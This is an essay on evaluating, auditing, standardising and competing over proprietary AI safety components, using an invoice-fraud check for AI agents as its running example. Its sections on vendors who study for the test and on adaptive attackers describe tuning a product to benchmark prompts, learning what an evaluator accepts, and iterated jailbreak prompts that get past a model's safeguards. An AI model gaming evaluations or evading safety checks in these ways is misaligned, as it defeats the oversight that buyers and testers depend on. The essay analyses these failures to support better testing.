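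Every official score applies to one version of the benchmark, and the version numbers are a little confusing. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes version 1.1, which covers English and French, but in June 2026 MLCommons called its safety benchmark version 1.0. It also listed a draft version 0.5 of a separate benchmark for resistance to deliberate attacks. A buyer should go by the version printed on the grade report.

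AILuminate can't grade the accounts department's fraud check, because it tests chatbots on single prompts, not agents on payments, and doesn't test safety components separately. It can test a chatbot with a component attached, though, so a buyer could compare the chatbot's results with and without the component. If the chatbot gave 300 violating answers alone and 60 with the component, the component would have removed about 80% of them. But it might have done so by blocking nearly everything, and MLCommons admits that a system could avoid all hazardous behaviour while producing nothing useful. A hidden test for fraud checks would therefore need honest invoices as well as fraudulent ones.

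### Vendors who study for the test

Hidden test questions don't stay hidden forever, because many closed products run on their vendors' servers and testers have to send the questions there. MLCommons warns that anyone who records the questions could easily include them in later training data, even by accident. The product would then do well on the test without improving at anything else.

MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. These make it easier to detect a product tuned to the old prompts, because it should do worse on new ones. If a fraud check misses 1% of the old cases but 6% of 500 new cases of the same kind, its vendor has probably tuned it to the old ones, deliberately or not.

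Developers who take the official test receive only a grade report, not a list of the questions they failed. This protects the questions but makes it harder for an honest developer to find the fault. The practice tests help by showing how the evaluator classified each answer. However, the online practice test uses the same private evaluator as the official test, so a developer who ran it many times could learn what the evaluator tends to accept.

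Vendors can also improve their results by taking the test repeatedly. Suppose a fraud check must detect at least 95% of 200 fraudulent invoices. A product that really detects 93% will pass by luck about 17% of the time. If its vendor can take the test five times, with fresh invoices each time, the chance of passing at least once is about 60%. A testing body can limit the number of attempts, publish every result, or use a larger test. With 2,000 invoices, the same product would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing on a single attempt.

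MLCommons backs its safeguards with rules that forbid developers from tuning a system to refuse questions selectively on the tested topics. A system they advertise with a grade must also have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one that earned it. Ghosh and colleagues write that even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. This penalty is severe, but many violations would be hard to detect, and a small penalty would do little to deter a vendor who expected not to be caught.

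### How much 300 cases can prove

Suppose an independent tester sends a fraud check 300 fraudulent invoices and it catches them all. The tester can't conclude that it catches every fraud, but can put a limit on how many it misses. If the product misses a share p of frauds, and the test cases are independent, the chance that it catches n in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 0.049, so a product that missed 1% of frauds would get a perfect result slightly less than 5% of the time. After a perfect result, statisticians can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. When there are no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 frauds with no misses. One miss in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

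The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that a component holds fewer than 0.1% of honest payments, a tester needs about 3,000 honest payments with no false alarm. The accounts department makes 10,000 payments a month, so it can easily supply these. But it sees only about 20 frauds a month, so collecting 300 would take 15 months. To test detection, testers will usually have to write their own examples of fraud or pool real ones from several companies.

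Such examples may not be independent. If a tester makes 300 invoices by changing the names and amounts in 10 originals, a product that recognises an original will probably recognise all 30 of its copies. In the worst case, the 300 invoices are equivalent to only 10 independent cases, and a perfect result shows only that the miss rate is below about 26%. AILuminate's suppliers could write some prompts as variations on an original, but MLCommons required them to submit the templates so that it could tell which prompts were related. Anyone who reports a detection rate for a safety component should also provide the templates and give the number of originals.

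The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. If all 300 invoices came by email from unknown suppliers, the result provides no evidence about cases where an employee changes a familiar supplier's account number.

The calculation doesn't hold against an adaptive opponent, because he doesn't choose his cases at random. Suppose the fraud check misses 1% of possible fraudulent invoices. By the same arithmetic the tester used, a fraudster who can try 300 varied invoices has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Once he finds one that works, he can send more like it, and the miss rate on his invoices may be close to 100%, even though the product hasn't changed since its perfect test.

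Ghosh and colleagues state that their prompts don't represent an expert who adapts to a specific model, who would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. They report early work by PRISM Eval, a company that develops adaptive tests, in which the effectiveness of prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Techniques that worked on one AI system were often less effective against others, which suggests that a fixed list of attacks can't measure every product fairly. MLCommons is drafting a benchmark that compares a system's ordinary safety with its safety under attack, and the size of the drop is more informative than either result alone.

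For a fraud check, the buyer could hire a team to attack the product for a fixed time and report how many attempts the first success took. That figure measures what a fraudster would have to spend, though a cleverer team might need fewer attempts. If the first success took 400 attempts, each requiring a new bank account, the product is probably good enough to protect $4,800 invoices.

### Looking inside without publishing

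Testers who can only send events and read replies will miss some faults that would be obvious from inside the model. A vendor can let selected outsiders inspect the model without publishing it.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspection by an auditor | How the model works, what it trained on and how it fails against someone with a copy | Covers one version at one time |
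| Embedded evaluator | How the vendor tests, changes and repairs the model over several months | Costs more, and the evaluator may grow too close to the vendor |
| Technical attestation | That the model now running is the one that an outsider tested | Provides no evidence that the model is any good |

An auditor with access to the model would soon discover that a drift score was only a counter. She could also check whether the test questions appear in the training data, and run thousands of attacks without the vendor's usual limits on attempts. Running these attacks is the most practical way to estimate the detection rate against people who have studied a copy of the model. She would sign a confidentiality agreement and publish the rates without details that would help an attacker. Readers then have to trust her summary, so she should at least report the number of cases, the time she spent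 and what the vendor refused to show her.

A short-term evaluator's findings may be out of date within a week if the vendor updates the model. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the vendor for a longer period, could follow these changes. He might notice that the vendor had skipped its usual tests before a hurried release, which no examination of the finished model would reveal. This works only if he can choose what to examine and can report problems without the vendor's permission. A small firm that sells a single fraud check may not be able to afford an embedded evaluator, so the arrangement makes more sense for large AI developers and for vendors whose components protect many customers.

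Attestation addresses a simpler worry, that a vendor might have an excellent model tested and then run a cheaper one. The tester calculates a digital fingerprint of the exact software and weights that passed. When the vendor's server starts the model, a protected part of its processor takes a fingerprint of the software and weights being loaded, then signs that fingerprint with a key the vendor can't read. The customer checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints, which won't match if even one weight differs. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights.

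Attestation has to cover everything that affects the verdict. MLCommons treats any change to a chatbot's settings or filters as creating a different system, and attestation for a fraud check should likewise include its rules and the code that prepares each event. A separate fingerprint for the cut-offs would let a customer change them without invalidating the rest. The customer must also trust the maker of the processor, and each update needs a new test before its fingerprint is useful. Attestation for AARM products is still some way off, since Errico lists protected hardware among the topics for future research.

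A customer can run a cruder test today by sending the vendor the same 200 test invoices every week and comparing the replies. If 15 verdicts change from one week to the next, the vendor has probably changed something, and the customer can ask what. This test costs almost nothing, but it won't catch a vendor who recognises the test invoices and treats them specially.

### Who pays the auditor

The usual objection to private audits is that the vendor pays for them. An auditor who fails a product may lose the client to a more lenient auditor. Secrecy makes this problem worse because few other people can notice a careless audit.

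Auditors' dependence on their reputations is only moderately reassuring for safety components, because buyers may never find out which frauds a product missed. MLCommons faces a similar objection, since employees of AI companies helped develop its benchmark. It responds that its directors have a duty to the organisation, that several outside suppliers wrote the prompts, and that companies have little or no long-term incentive to cheat. The last point is weak, because a vendor that needs a sale this quarter has good reason to want a better grade now. The use of outside suppliers is a better answer. A hidden test with a fixed scoring rule also leaves a tester much less room to be generous than an interview does.

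Another option is to change who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories had chosen and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution. A standards body could copy all three measures by having vendors pay into a common fund, assigning the auditors itself and repeating a sample of their tests. The effect might be smaller for AI, because judging a scoring model takes more discretion than measuring pollution.

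Auditors can talk to vendors and still be independent. Antivirus companies have sold detectors whose workings are private for decades, and AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti Malware Solutions v1.2* (2019) is that industry's attempt to make outside tests fairer. It says that testers and vendors must remain independent, but that tests are more likely to be fair if the two communicate about the product and the method. For example, a vendor may know that a tester has left an important feature switched off. The tester can listen to such corrections, and publish them, without letting the vendor choose the test cases.

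Legislators can also regulate the auditors. California bill AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. A public register would help buyers check an auditor's history. But vendors could still choose the most lenient auditor on it, so randomly assigning auditors would probably do more.

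## Switching, lock-in and competition between vendors

An accounts department may find a better fraud check than the one it uses and still not buy it, because changing vendors costs money. This table uses invented figures to show which costs a common interface can reduce.

| Cost of changing vendor | Separate interfaces | Common interface |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the product to six agent platforms | $30,000 | $4,000 |
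| Rewriting the company's rules | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Recalibrating the cut-offs | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Moving or rebuilding the history of past cases | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Retraining managers and engineers | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $90,000 | $54,000 |

If the company expects to keep a new product for three years, the cost of switching works out to $30,000 a year with separate interfaces. Its current vendor can therefore charge up to $30,000 a year more than an equally good rival and still keep the customer. With a common interface, that limit falls to $18,000 a year.

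The margin also lets a vendor with a weaker detector keep its customers. The company receives about 240 fraudulent invoices a year and loses $4,800 on each one that gets through. At equal prices, switching is worthwhile only if the new product catches at least seven more frauds a year. A common interface lowers that number to four, so the current vendor has to keep its detection rate closer to the best on the market.

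Vendors know that a customer will find it hard to switch later, so they compete to win it at the start, perhaps by connecting all six platforms free of charge. These early discounts offset some of the extra money the buyer pays once it is locked in. The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, in a 2007 survey of research on lock-in, describe this pattern as bargains followed by rip-offs. A company that compares only first-year prices will overlook the higher prices that come later.

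Carmen Matutes and Pierre Regibeau showed in 1988 that compatibility can raise prices. If a firm sells a platform and a safety check that work only with each other, a discount on the check also sells more of its platforms. Once customers can mix products from different firms, some of those extra platform sales go to rivals, and the firm has less reason to offer the discount. Buyers may still prefer compatible products because they can choose the combination that suits them.

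Small specialists probably gain the most from a common interface. Suppose a firm detects fraud in building contractors' invoices and has 50 potential customers on each of six platforms, all willing to pay $1,000 a year. It could earn $300,000 a year. If each connector costs $40,000 a year to maintain, six connectors leave $60,000 for the detector itself, while one leaves $260,000. A detector that costs $150,000 a year is then viable only with a common interface. The same $200,000 saving would matter little to a vendor with 30,000 customers.

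Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by Chris Hughes, one of AARM's co-chairs, lists six products whose makers independently added hooks for intercepting an agent's actions, including the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A specialist vendor can use these hooks to attach a check to each product, but it needs six separate connectors until the makers agree on a format.

### What a buyer still loses

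More than half of the original $90,000 switching cost remains after the interface becomes common. Rules that depend only on standard verdicts still work after a change of vendor, but the company has probably written others, such as an exception for a plumber whose invoices the old product always flagged. The new product may accept the plumber's invoices and flag someone else's. The company also has to set new cut-offs for the new product's scores, which means running it in audit mode for a few months while paying for both products.

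Historical data is harder to divide between the company and the old vendor. The company can export its own payments, but over four years the vendor may have built a profile of what each supplier normally charges, and the vendor can argue that these profiles are part of its scoring model. The company can't export what its staff have learned about the old product. A manager who has reviewed 2,000 alarms knows that the product is usually wrong about invoices with two addresses and right about changed bank details. She has to learn the new product's patterns from scratch, and she'll probably make more mistakes for a while.

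An American judge has ordered a remedy for both kinds of lock-in. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in September Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to break up Google's advertising technology business. She instead required Google to connect its tools to Prebid, an open-source standard for online advertising auctions, and to let publishers export their data so that they can switch more easily. She presumably thought a common interface wouldn't be enough by itself. It is too early to know how many publishers will leave.

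Buyers of safety components can ask for the same right in their contracts. If the old product kept its receipts in a common format, the company could send last year's 120,000 payments to a prospective vendor and see which ones the vendor's product would have flagged. Of the 240 frauds among those payments, a product that detects 95% would miss about 12, and one that detects 90% would miss about 24. In a three-month trial with 60 frauds, they would miss about 3 and 6, and chance could easily hide or reverse that difference.

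This comparison favours the old product slightly. The company knows about past frauds mainly because the old product caught them or somebody complained. If the new product flags a fraud that nobody ever noticed, the company will count it as a false alarm.

### Who pays for a good detector

Suppose a vendor spends $5 million on training and testing a detector, then charges each of 500 customers $5,000 a year more than the detector costs to run. It recovers the money in two years. If it had to publish the weights, a rival could offer the same detector for little more than the running cost, and the vendor would never recover its investment. A vendor that expects this might not build the detector. A common interface strengthens this argument for keeping weights private, because a vendor that can no longer rely on lock-in has to earn its profit from a detector that is hard to copy.

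Companies can fund detectors without keeping them secret. OpenAI and Meta have given some away, but both earn their money from other products, and neither has an obvious reason to maintain a free detector for invoice fraud. Secrecy also wastes money, because if ten vendors each spend $5 million learning to recognise much the same frauds, their customers eventually pay for the work ten times.

The more serious objection is that keeping models private rewards investment only if buyers can tell good models from poor ones. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show what happens when they can't. Suppose a good fraud check detects 95% of frauds and costs its vendor $70,000 a year per customer, while a poor one detects 90% and costs $30,000. The good one catches 12 more frauds a year, which saves the buyer $57,600, more than the extra $40,000 it costs to supply.

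Suppose buyers can't tell good products from poor ones and think that half are good. An unknown product is then worth only $28,800 more to them than one they know to be poor. If poor products sell for $30,000, nobody will pay more than $58,800 for an unknown one, and the good vendor can't cover its $70,000 cost. It leaves the market or lowers its quality, even though every buyer would have paid for the better product if they could identify it. Buyers who can't judge detection quality will probably choose by price, or pick the brand that nobody will blame them for choosing.

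Yoo makes the related point that companies building AI systems from other firms' parts need a way to verify that each part performs as expected, unless they are willing to trust their suppliers. Independent detection tests are one remedy, and a guarantee is another. If vendors refunded $4,000 for every missed fraud, the good vendor would pay about $48,000 a year and the poor one $96,000, a difference that exceeds the poor vendor's $40,000 saving. The contract would also have to limit false alarms, since a vendor could avoid refunds by holding every payment, and it would not cover frauds that nobody discovers.

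### How a standard gets stuck

A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable as more people use compatible products. Interfaces have strong network effects because vendors and platforms each support the interface that the other uses. This helps a good standard spread but also makes a bad one hard to replace.

Suppose 16 firms use an old interface, and each firm gains $2,000 a year for every other firm on the same interface. A new design would add a further $10,000 a year for each of its users. If n is the number of other firms on an interface, its annual value to a firm, in thousands of dollars, is

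old interface: 2n

new interface: 10 + 2n

Each firm now gets 30 and would get 40 if all of them switched to the new interface. But a firm that switches alone gets only 10, and switching doesn't benefit a firm until at least six others have done it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that firms can overcome this problem if each is sure that the others would follow. If they are unsure, they may all stay with a design that none of them prefers. A standards body can help by letting firms commit to a change together. A firm can also support both interfaces for a time, at extra cost.

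Standardizing is riskiest when a group settles on a design before anyone knows what works. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes how this happened with internet standards in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) planned its Open Systems Interconnection architecture in advance, with the backing of many governments, but the result was too complicated for practical use. The IETF's protocols won instead, after it asked for "rough consensus and running code" and judged proposals by whether they worked. By this reasoning, MCP's maintainers are right to keep interceptors experimental for now, even though the label makes buyers nervous.

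Standards take time to revise. At the OpenID Foundation, review and voting take at least 74 days after drafting ends. That is reasonable for a message format but far too slow for responding to a new kind of fraud, which is one reason to leave detection rules out of the standard.

Agreement can also weaken a standard. If one of six platforms can't supply the session's earlier actions, its owner will want that field to be optional. Vendors then can't rely on the field, and their detectors have to work with whatever all six platforms can provide. AARM's Core and Extended levels are a sensible way to avoid this, because a weaker product can meet Core without lowering the requirements for Extended.

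Private extensions to a standard can favor a platform's own products. Suppose a platform sends its own fraud check a detailed summary of the session but sends outside checks only the standard fields. Every vendor conforms to the standard, but the platform's check catches more fraud because it receives more information. Customers would reasonably conclude that it has the better scoring model. A standard could prevent this by requiring platforms to offer outside checks every field that their own checks receive, subject to the customer's permission.

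There can also be too many standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google.org, cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and describes firms that don't know which to follow. The report predicts that consistent rules across countries will make it easier for new firms to enter a market.

### Who runs the current efforts

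Vanta gave AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance in April 2026. Errico explains that such a specification succeeds only if implementers, buyers and competitors all believe it will remain stable and neutral. He still leads AARM's technical direction.

The Cloud Security Alliance invites security practitioners, researchers, vendors, buyers and end users to join the AARM working group. Its invitation leaves out how the group votes, whether members pay, and whether they must license their patents. A vendor should find out all three before building a product around AARM.

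Taking part in meetings is probably cheaper than achieving conformance, which requires a security certification. If the certification cost $50,000, it would add $5,000 per customer for a vendor with 10 customers and $50 per customer for a vendor with 1,000. A start-up could also get stuck if large buyers require conformance before they sign, because AARM requires customers before it grants conformance. The requirements screen out products that have not been built, but they would be fairer to newcomers if a firm could take the technical test first and meet the other conditions later.

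MCP is governed differently. Anthropic created the protocol and in December 2025 transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic established with OpenAI and Block. The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of technical decisions. Paying for membership therefore doesn't buy a vote on whether MCP adopts interceptors. Money may still buy some influence, since companies that can pay engineers to work on a protocol full-time will write more of it. Bloomberg, whose engineers lead much of the work on interceptors, is also a member of the foundation.

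Patents matter in all of these groups because a standard can make a minor patent valuable. Suppose there are two ways to sign a receipt, and the unpatented one costs a vendor $2,000 a year more. Before the group chooses, the patent's owner can charge each vendor at most $2,000 a year. After the group chooses the patented method and every vendor has built it in, switching might cost each of them $50,000, so the owner can demand far more. Economists call this patent hold-up. Modest royalties can also add up. If ten owners each ask for 2% of a product's price, the vendor pays 20%.

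Groups can protect themselves by making members disclose relevant patents early and commit to licensing terms before the vote. MCP accepts new contributions under the Apache 2.0 licence, under which contributors license any of their patents that their contribution necessarily uses. The licence gives no protection against a patent owner who never contributed.

The US government has chosen to assist these efforts rather than write the standards itself. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes meetings and studies of gaps that should lead to voluntary guidelines, National Science Foundation funding for open-source projects, and research into agent identity and security. At the launch in February, the concrete results were a request for information on agent security, with replies due in March, and a concept paper on identity and authorization, with comments due in April. NIST also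 scheduled listening sessions, starting in April, about what keeps particular industries from adopting AI, and promised guidelines in the following months.

These first steps collected opinions but produced nothing a vendor could implement. For buyers of private detectors, the most useful part of the plan is its promise to develop security evaluations that consumers can use to compare products. A public body could publish comparisons that no vendor has paid for, which would do more to address Akerlof's problem than another message format.

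### The case for private, voluntary standards

Mueller and Yoo give the fullest defence of leaving standard-setting to private bodies. They claim only that private standards are better than the realistic alternatives, chiefly government regulation. If a regulator picks a poor specification, everyone has to use it, whereas a voluntary standard succeeds only if people choose it. For example, many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi had better range and speed and won that market.

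Standards bodies also compete with one another. Tim Berners-Lee and other web pioneers founded the World Wide Web Consortium because they were frustrated with slow discussions at the IETF. Private bodies can also draw on people who build the technology, so they may notice changes sooner. European officials spent more than a year designing an AI law around single-purpose systems, then had to rewrite it after ChatGPT appeared.

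Vendors can ignore a voluntary standard. Mueller and Yoo concede that firms have strong reasons to adopt standards that make products compatible, but much weaker reasons to adopt standards that impose costs without an immediate benefit. A safety vendor gains customers by supporting a common event format, but if its detector is poor, it gains nothing by publishing error rates on a common test. Voluntary standards may therefore work well for interfaces and messages but fail for performance thresholds, unless large buyers, insurers or legislators insist on them.

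A second worry is a race to the bottom, in which companies take their work to whichever standards body has the weakest requirements. Mueller and Yoo reply that this would bring bad publicity and invite regulation. Existing law also gives companies some reason to meet recognised standards, since a court may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that falsely claim to comply, which should help buyers who see "AARM-compliant" in an advertisement.

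The threat of regulation is a less convincing safeguard. Mueller and Yoo rely on it to discourage abuse of private standards, but they also cite the second Trump administration's hostility to regulators as a reason to prefer an approach that needs fewer of them. The threat has little force if companies don't expect regulation.

Large companies may also capture the process. They can afford full-time standards specialists, and they may favour designs that raise smaller rivals' costs. A formally open process offers limited protection, because consensus in a standards body doesn't require unanimity. If civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object, the other 85% can still declare a consensus once they have seriously considered the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each class of participant, and they support stipends for groups that can't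 afford to attend. For safety components, the companies that run agents should form one of these classes, since vendors and platforms both profit when customers find it hard to leave.

Standards bodies vary widely in how easy they are to take part in. The IETF has no formal membership, and anyone can join its discussions by email. ISO works through national bodies, so independent experts can't join directly, and it charges 199 Swiss francs for a copy of its main standard on managing AI. The usual definition of an open standard allows a modest charge for the text, but the charge will put off some of the small firms and charities that might have found mistakes in it.

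Mueller and Yoo also argue that regulators will struggle to set performance targets for AI because its risks are hard to reduce to simple measures. That is fair, but a private body faces the same difficulty when it sets a threshold for fraud detection.

### What rivals may agree on

Standards groups bring competitors together, which competition authorities normally regard with suspicion. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing between competitors regardless of any benefits, but usually judge standards by weighing the benefits against the harm.

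Vendors that agree on a format can still set their own prices, improve their detectors and sell to anyone. A shared format also makes their products easier to compare and replace, which tends to increase competition. By contrast, agreeing on prices removes competition, and agreeing not to deal with a rival can drive it out of the market.

| Agreement between vendors | Likely view in the United States |
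|---|---|
| Use the same event format and verdicts | Usually lawful |
| Recognise a conformance test that any vendor can take | Usually lawful if the rules and reviewers are fair |
| Publish error rates on the same test | Usually lawful if each vendor decides how well to perform |
| Charge at least $60,000 a year | Illegal |
| Refuse to connect to platforms that use a particular rival | Often illegal |
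| Delay better detectors until everyone is ready | A serious risk, because it limits what customers can buy |

Agreeing on a standard can come close to illegal collusion, as a European case shows. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over equipment that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, and so avoided competing to clean better than the law required. The Commission did not object to their agreeing on a standard filler neck for the same tanks. Among vendors of AI safety components, a common event format is like the standard filler neck, while an agreement not to advertise a detection rate above 95% would be like the agreement on tank size.

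Misusing control of a conformance test can also break competition law. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1982, an executive of a company that made safety cut-offs for boilers also served on the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the relevant code. He helped produce an official letter suggesting that a rival's cut-off was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed it to customers. The court held the society liable for the harm to competition. AARM's reviewers include builders of competing products, so the Cloud Security Alliance has a legal reason as well as an ethical one to keep them from reviewing rivals' applications.

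Vendors must also be careful with the data they handle. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two US appeals courts that considered pricing algorithms focused on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. A vendor that runs fraud checks for several building firms sees what each of them pays its suppliers. If it used those figures to advise the firms on prices, using a public message format would not be a defence.

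In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration, which dated from 2000. They opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and took comments until May, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they were still working on the update in July.

AI developers' talks on safety have become politically contentious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that the three companies are cooperating and that OpenAI believes this needs no exemption from competition law. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, and likened them to digging a moat. Two senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by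 Chinese companies to extract technology. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

Most of this dispute concerns agreements to slow development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such agreements as limits on output or innovation, and that the law protecting joint research offers only partial protection. A lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress. Shared capability thresholds fall somewhere between a shared format and an agreement to slow development. aicentral notes that a company helping to set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can be released. This is a reason to include outsiders in setting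 the threshold and to let each developer decide on its own releases.

Agreements on interfaces have much firmer support. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests as a model a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, as opposed to prices, output, customers or strategic plans. Event formats and verdict codes are clearly technical in this sense. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Companies can also describe a planned collaboration to the department and ask whether it would object. A group that only wants to agree on message formats probably doesn't need to ask, but one that plans to exclude products below a certain detection rate should.

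## Shared blind spots and the exchange of findings

A common interface makes it cheaper to change vendors, but it could also lead most companies to the same vendor. If one fraud check gets the best grade on a public test and works with every platform, few buyers have a reason to choose another. A fault in that one implementation of the standard would then affect all its users at once.

Flaws in widely used software have affected many users at once, in both open and proprietary products. In 2014 researchers found a serious bug, known as Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, an open-source program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. The bug left about half a million websites vulnerable, although the encryption standard was sound and other programs that implemented it did not have the bug. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its proprietary detection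 software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Suppose 500 companies all use the same fraud check, which misses 10% of fraudulent invoices. A fraudster who finds a $4,800 invoice that gets past it can send that invoice to every company and collect $2.4 million. If the companies instead divide equally among ten checks, and each of the other nine has a 10% chance of missing this invoice, he can expect to fool the 50 companies that use the first check and 45 of the other 450, for $456,000. The average company misses 10% of ordinary frauds either way, so variety mainly protects against all the companies losing to the same fraud.

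The interface also makes recovery easier. A company can keep a second vendor's check connected in audit mode and switch to it within minutes if the first one fails. This provides less protection if the second check has the same blind spots.

### How much a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors each miss a fraction p of harmful cases, and the correlation between their misses is r. If r is 0, the misses are independent, and if r is 1, the detectors miss exactly the same cases. The share that both miss is

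p² + r p(1 − p)

Each detector's record is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two records is the share of cases that both miss, minus p², and each record has a variance of p(1 − p). Correlation is the covariance divided by that variance, and rearranging gives the formula.

The accounts department receives about 240 fraudulent invoices a year. If p is 0.1, a single detector misses 24 of them.

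| Correlation r | Share that both miss | Frauds that both miss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 13.2 |
| 1 | 10% | 24 |

At $4,800 per fraud, a second detector saves about $104,000 a year if its misses are independent of the first one's, but only about $52,000 if r is 0.5. If the second detector costs $60,000, it is worth buying only in the first case.

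Correlation matters even more for good detectors. If two detectors each miss 1% of cases and their misses are independent, both would miss 1 case in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, both would miss about 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many.

Separately developed detectors can have correlated misses because some frauds are harder to spot than others. Suppose every detector has a 50% chance of missing each of the hardest fifth of frauds and never misses the rest. Each misses 10% overall, but two of them both miss 0.2 × 0.5² = 5%, so the correlation r is about 0.44. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proved the general result in 1985. If q is the chance that a separately developed program fails on a given case, and p is the average of q over all cases, two such programs both fail on a share of cases equal to p² plus the variance of q, so their failures are independent only if every case is equally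 hard.

### Programs written separately

Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output whenever the results differed. This method, N-version programming, relies on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program, written independently from the same specification, on a million test cases each.

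The programs were extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent errors at the 99% confidence level. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, notes that many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same input.

The experiment covered one programming problem, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to it. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating what it had done. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from extra versions. Course notes from the University of Washington say this benefit may be additive but isn't multiplicative. A company with two fraud checks that each miss 10% of frauds can hope to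 miss fewer with both than with one, but it shouldn't multiply the two rates and expect to miss only 1%.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) attributes renewed interest in the method to the low cost of AI-written code. A vendor could now have a language model write ten versions of its fraud rules in an afternoon. But if the same model writes all ten, they may well be more alike than the programs written by Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers.

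### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The vendors' products may also share errors because many scoring models are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

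| Dataset | Same wrong answer, average pair | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard, 71 models | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

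These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they aren't values of r. The difference matters because a fraud check can miss a fraud in only one way. A third test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring r. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. If the misses of two fraud checks were that closely correlated, and each missed 10% of frauds, nearly 7% of frauds would get past both. The real figure for fraud could be much lower, though, because any mistake in a human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction, which raises the measured correlation.

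*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study answered wrongly. Even if every model had been wrong 80% of the time, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions. Typically, around 60% of the models chose the same wrong answer to one of these 160 questions. Faulty answer keys may explain some of these cases, since a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the key is wrong.

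The pattern has continued with newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

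At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is less encouraging for a safety component than it seems, because 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer nearly 99% of the time. Similarly, if a company held a payment whenever any one check objected, 15 poor fraud checks could catch almost every fraud but also hold a large share of honest payments.

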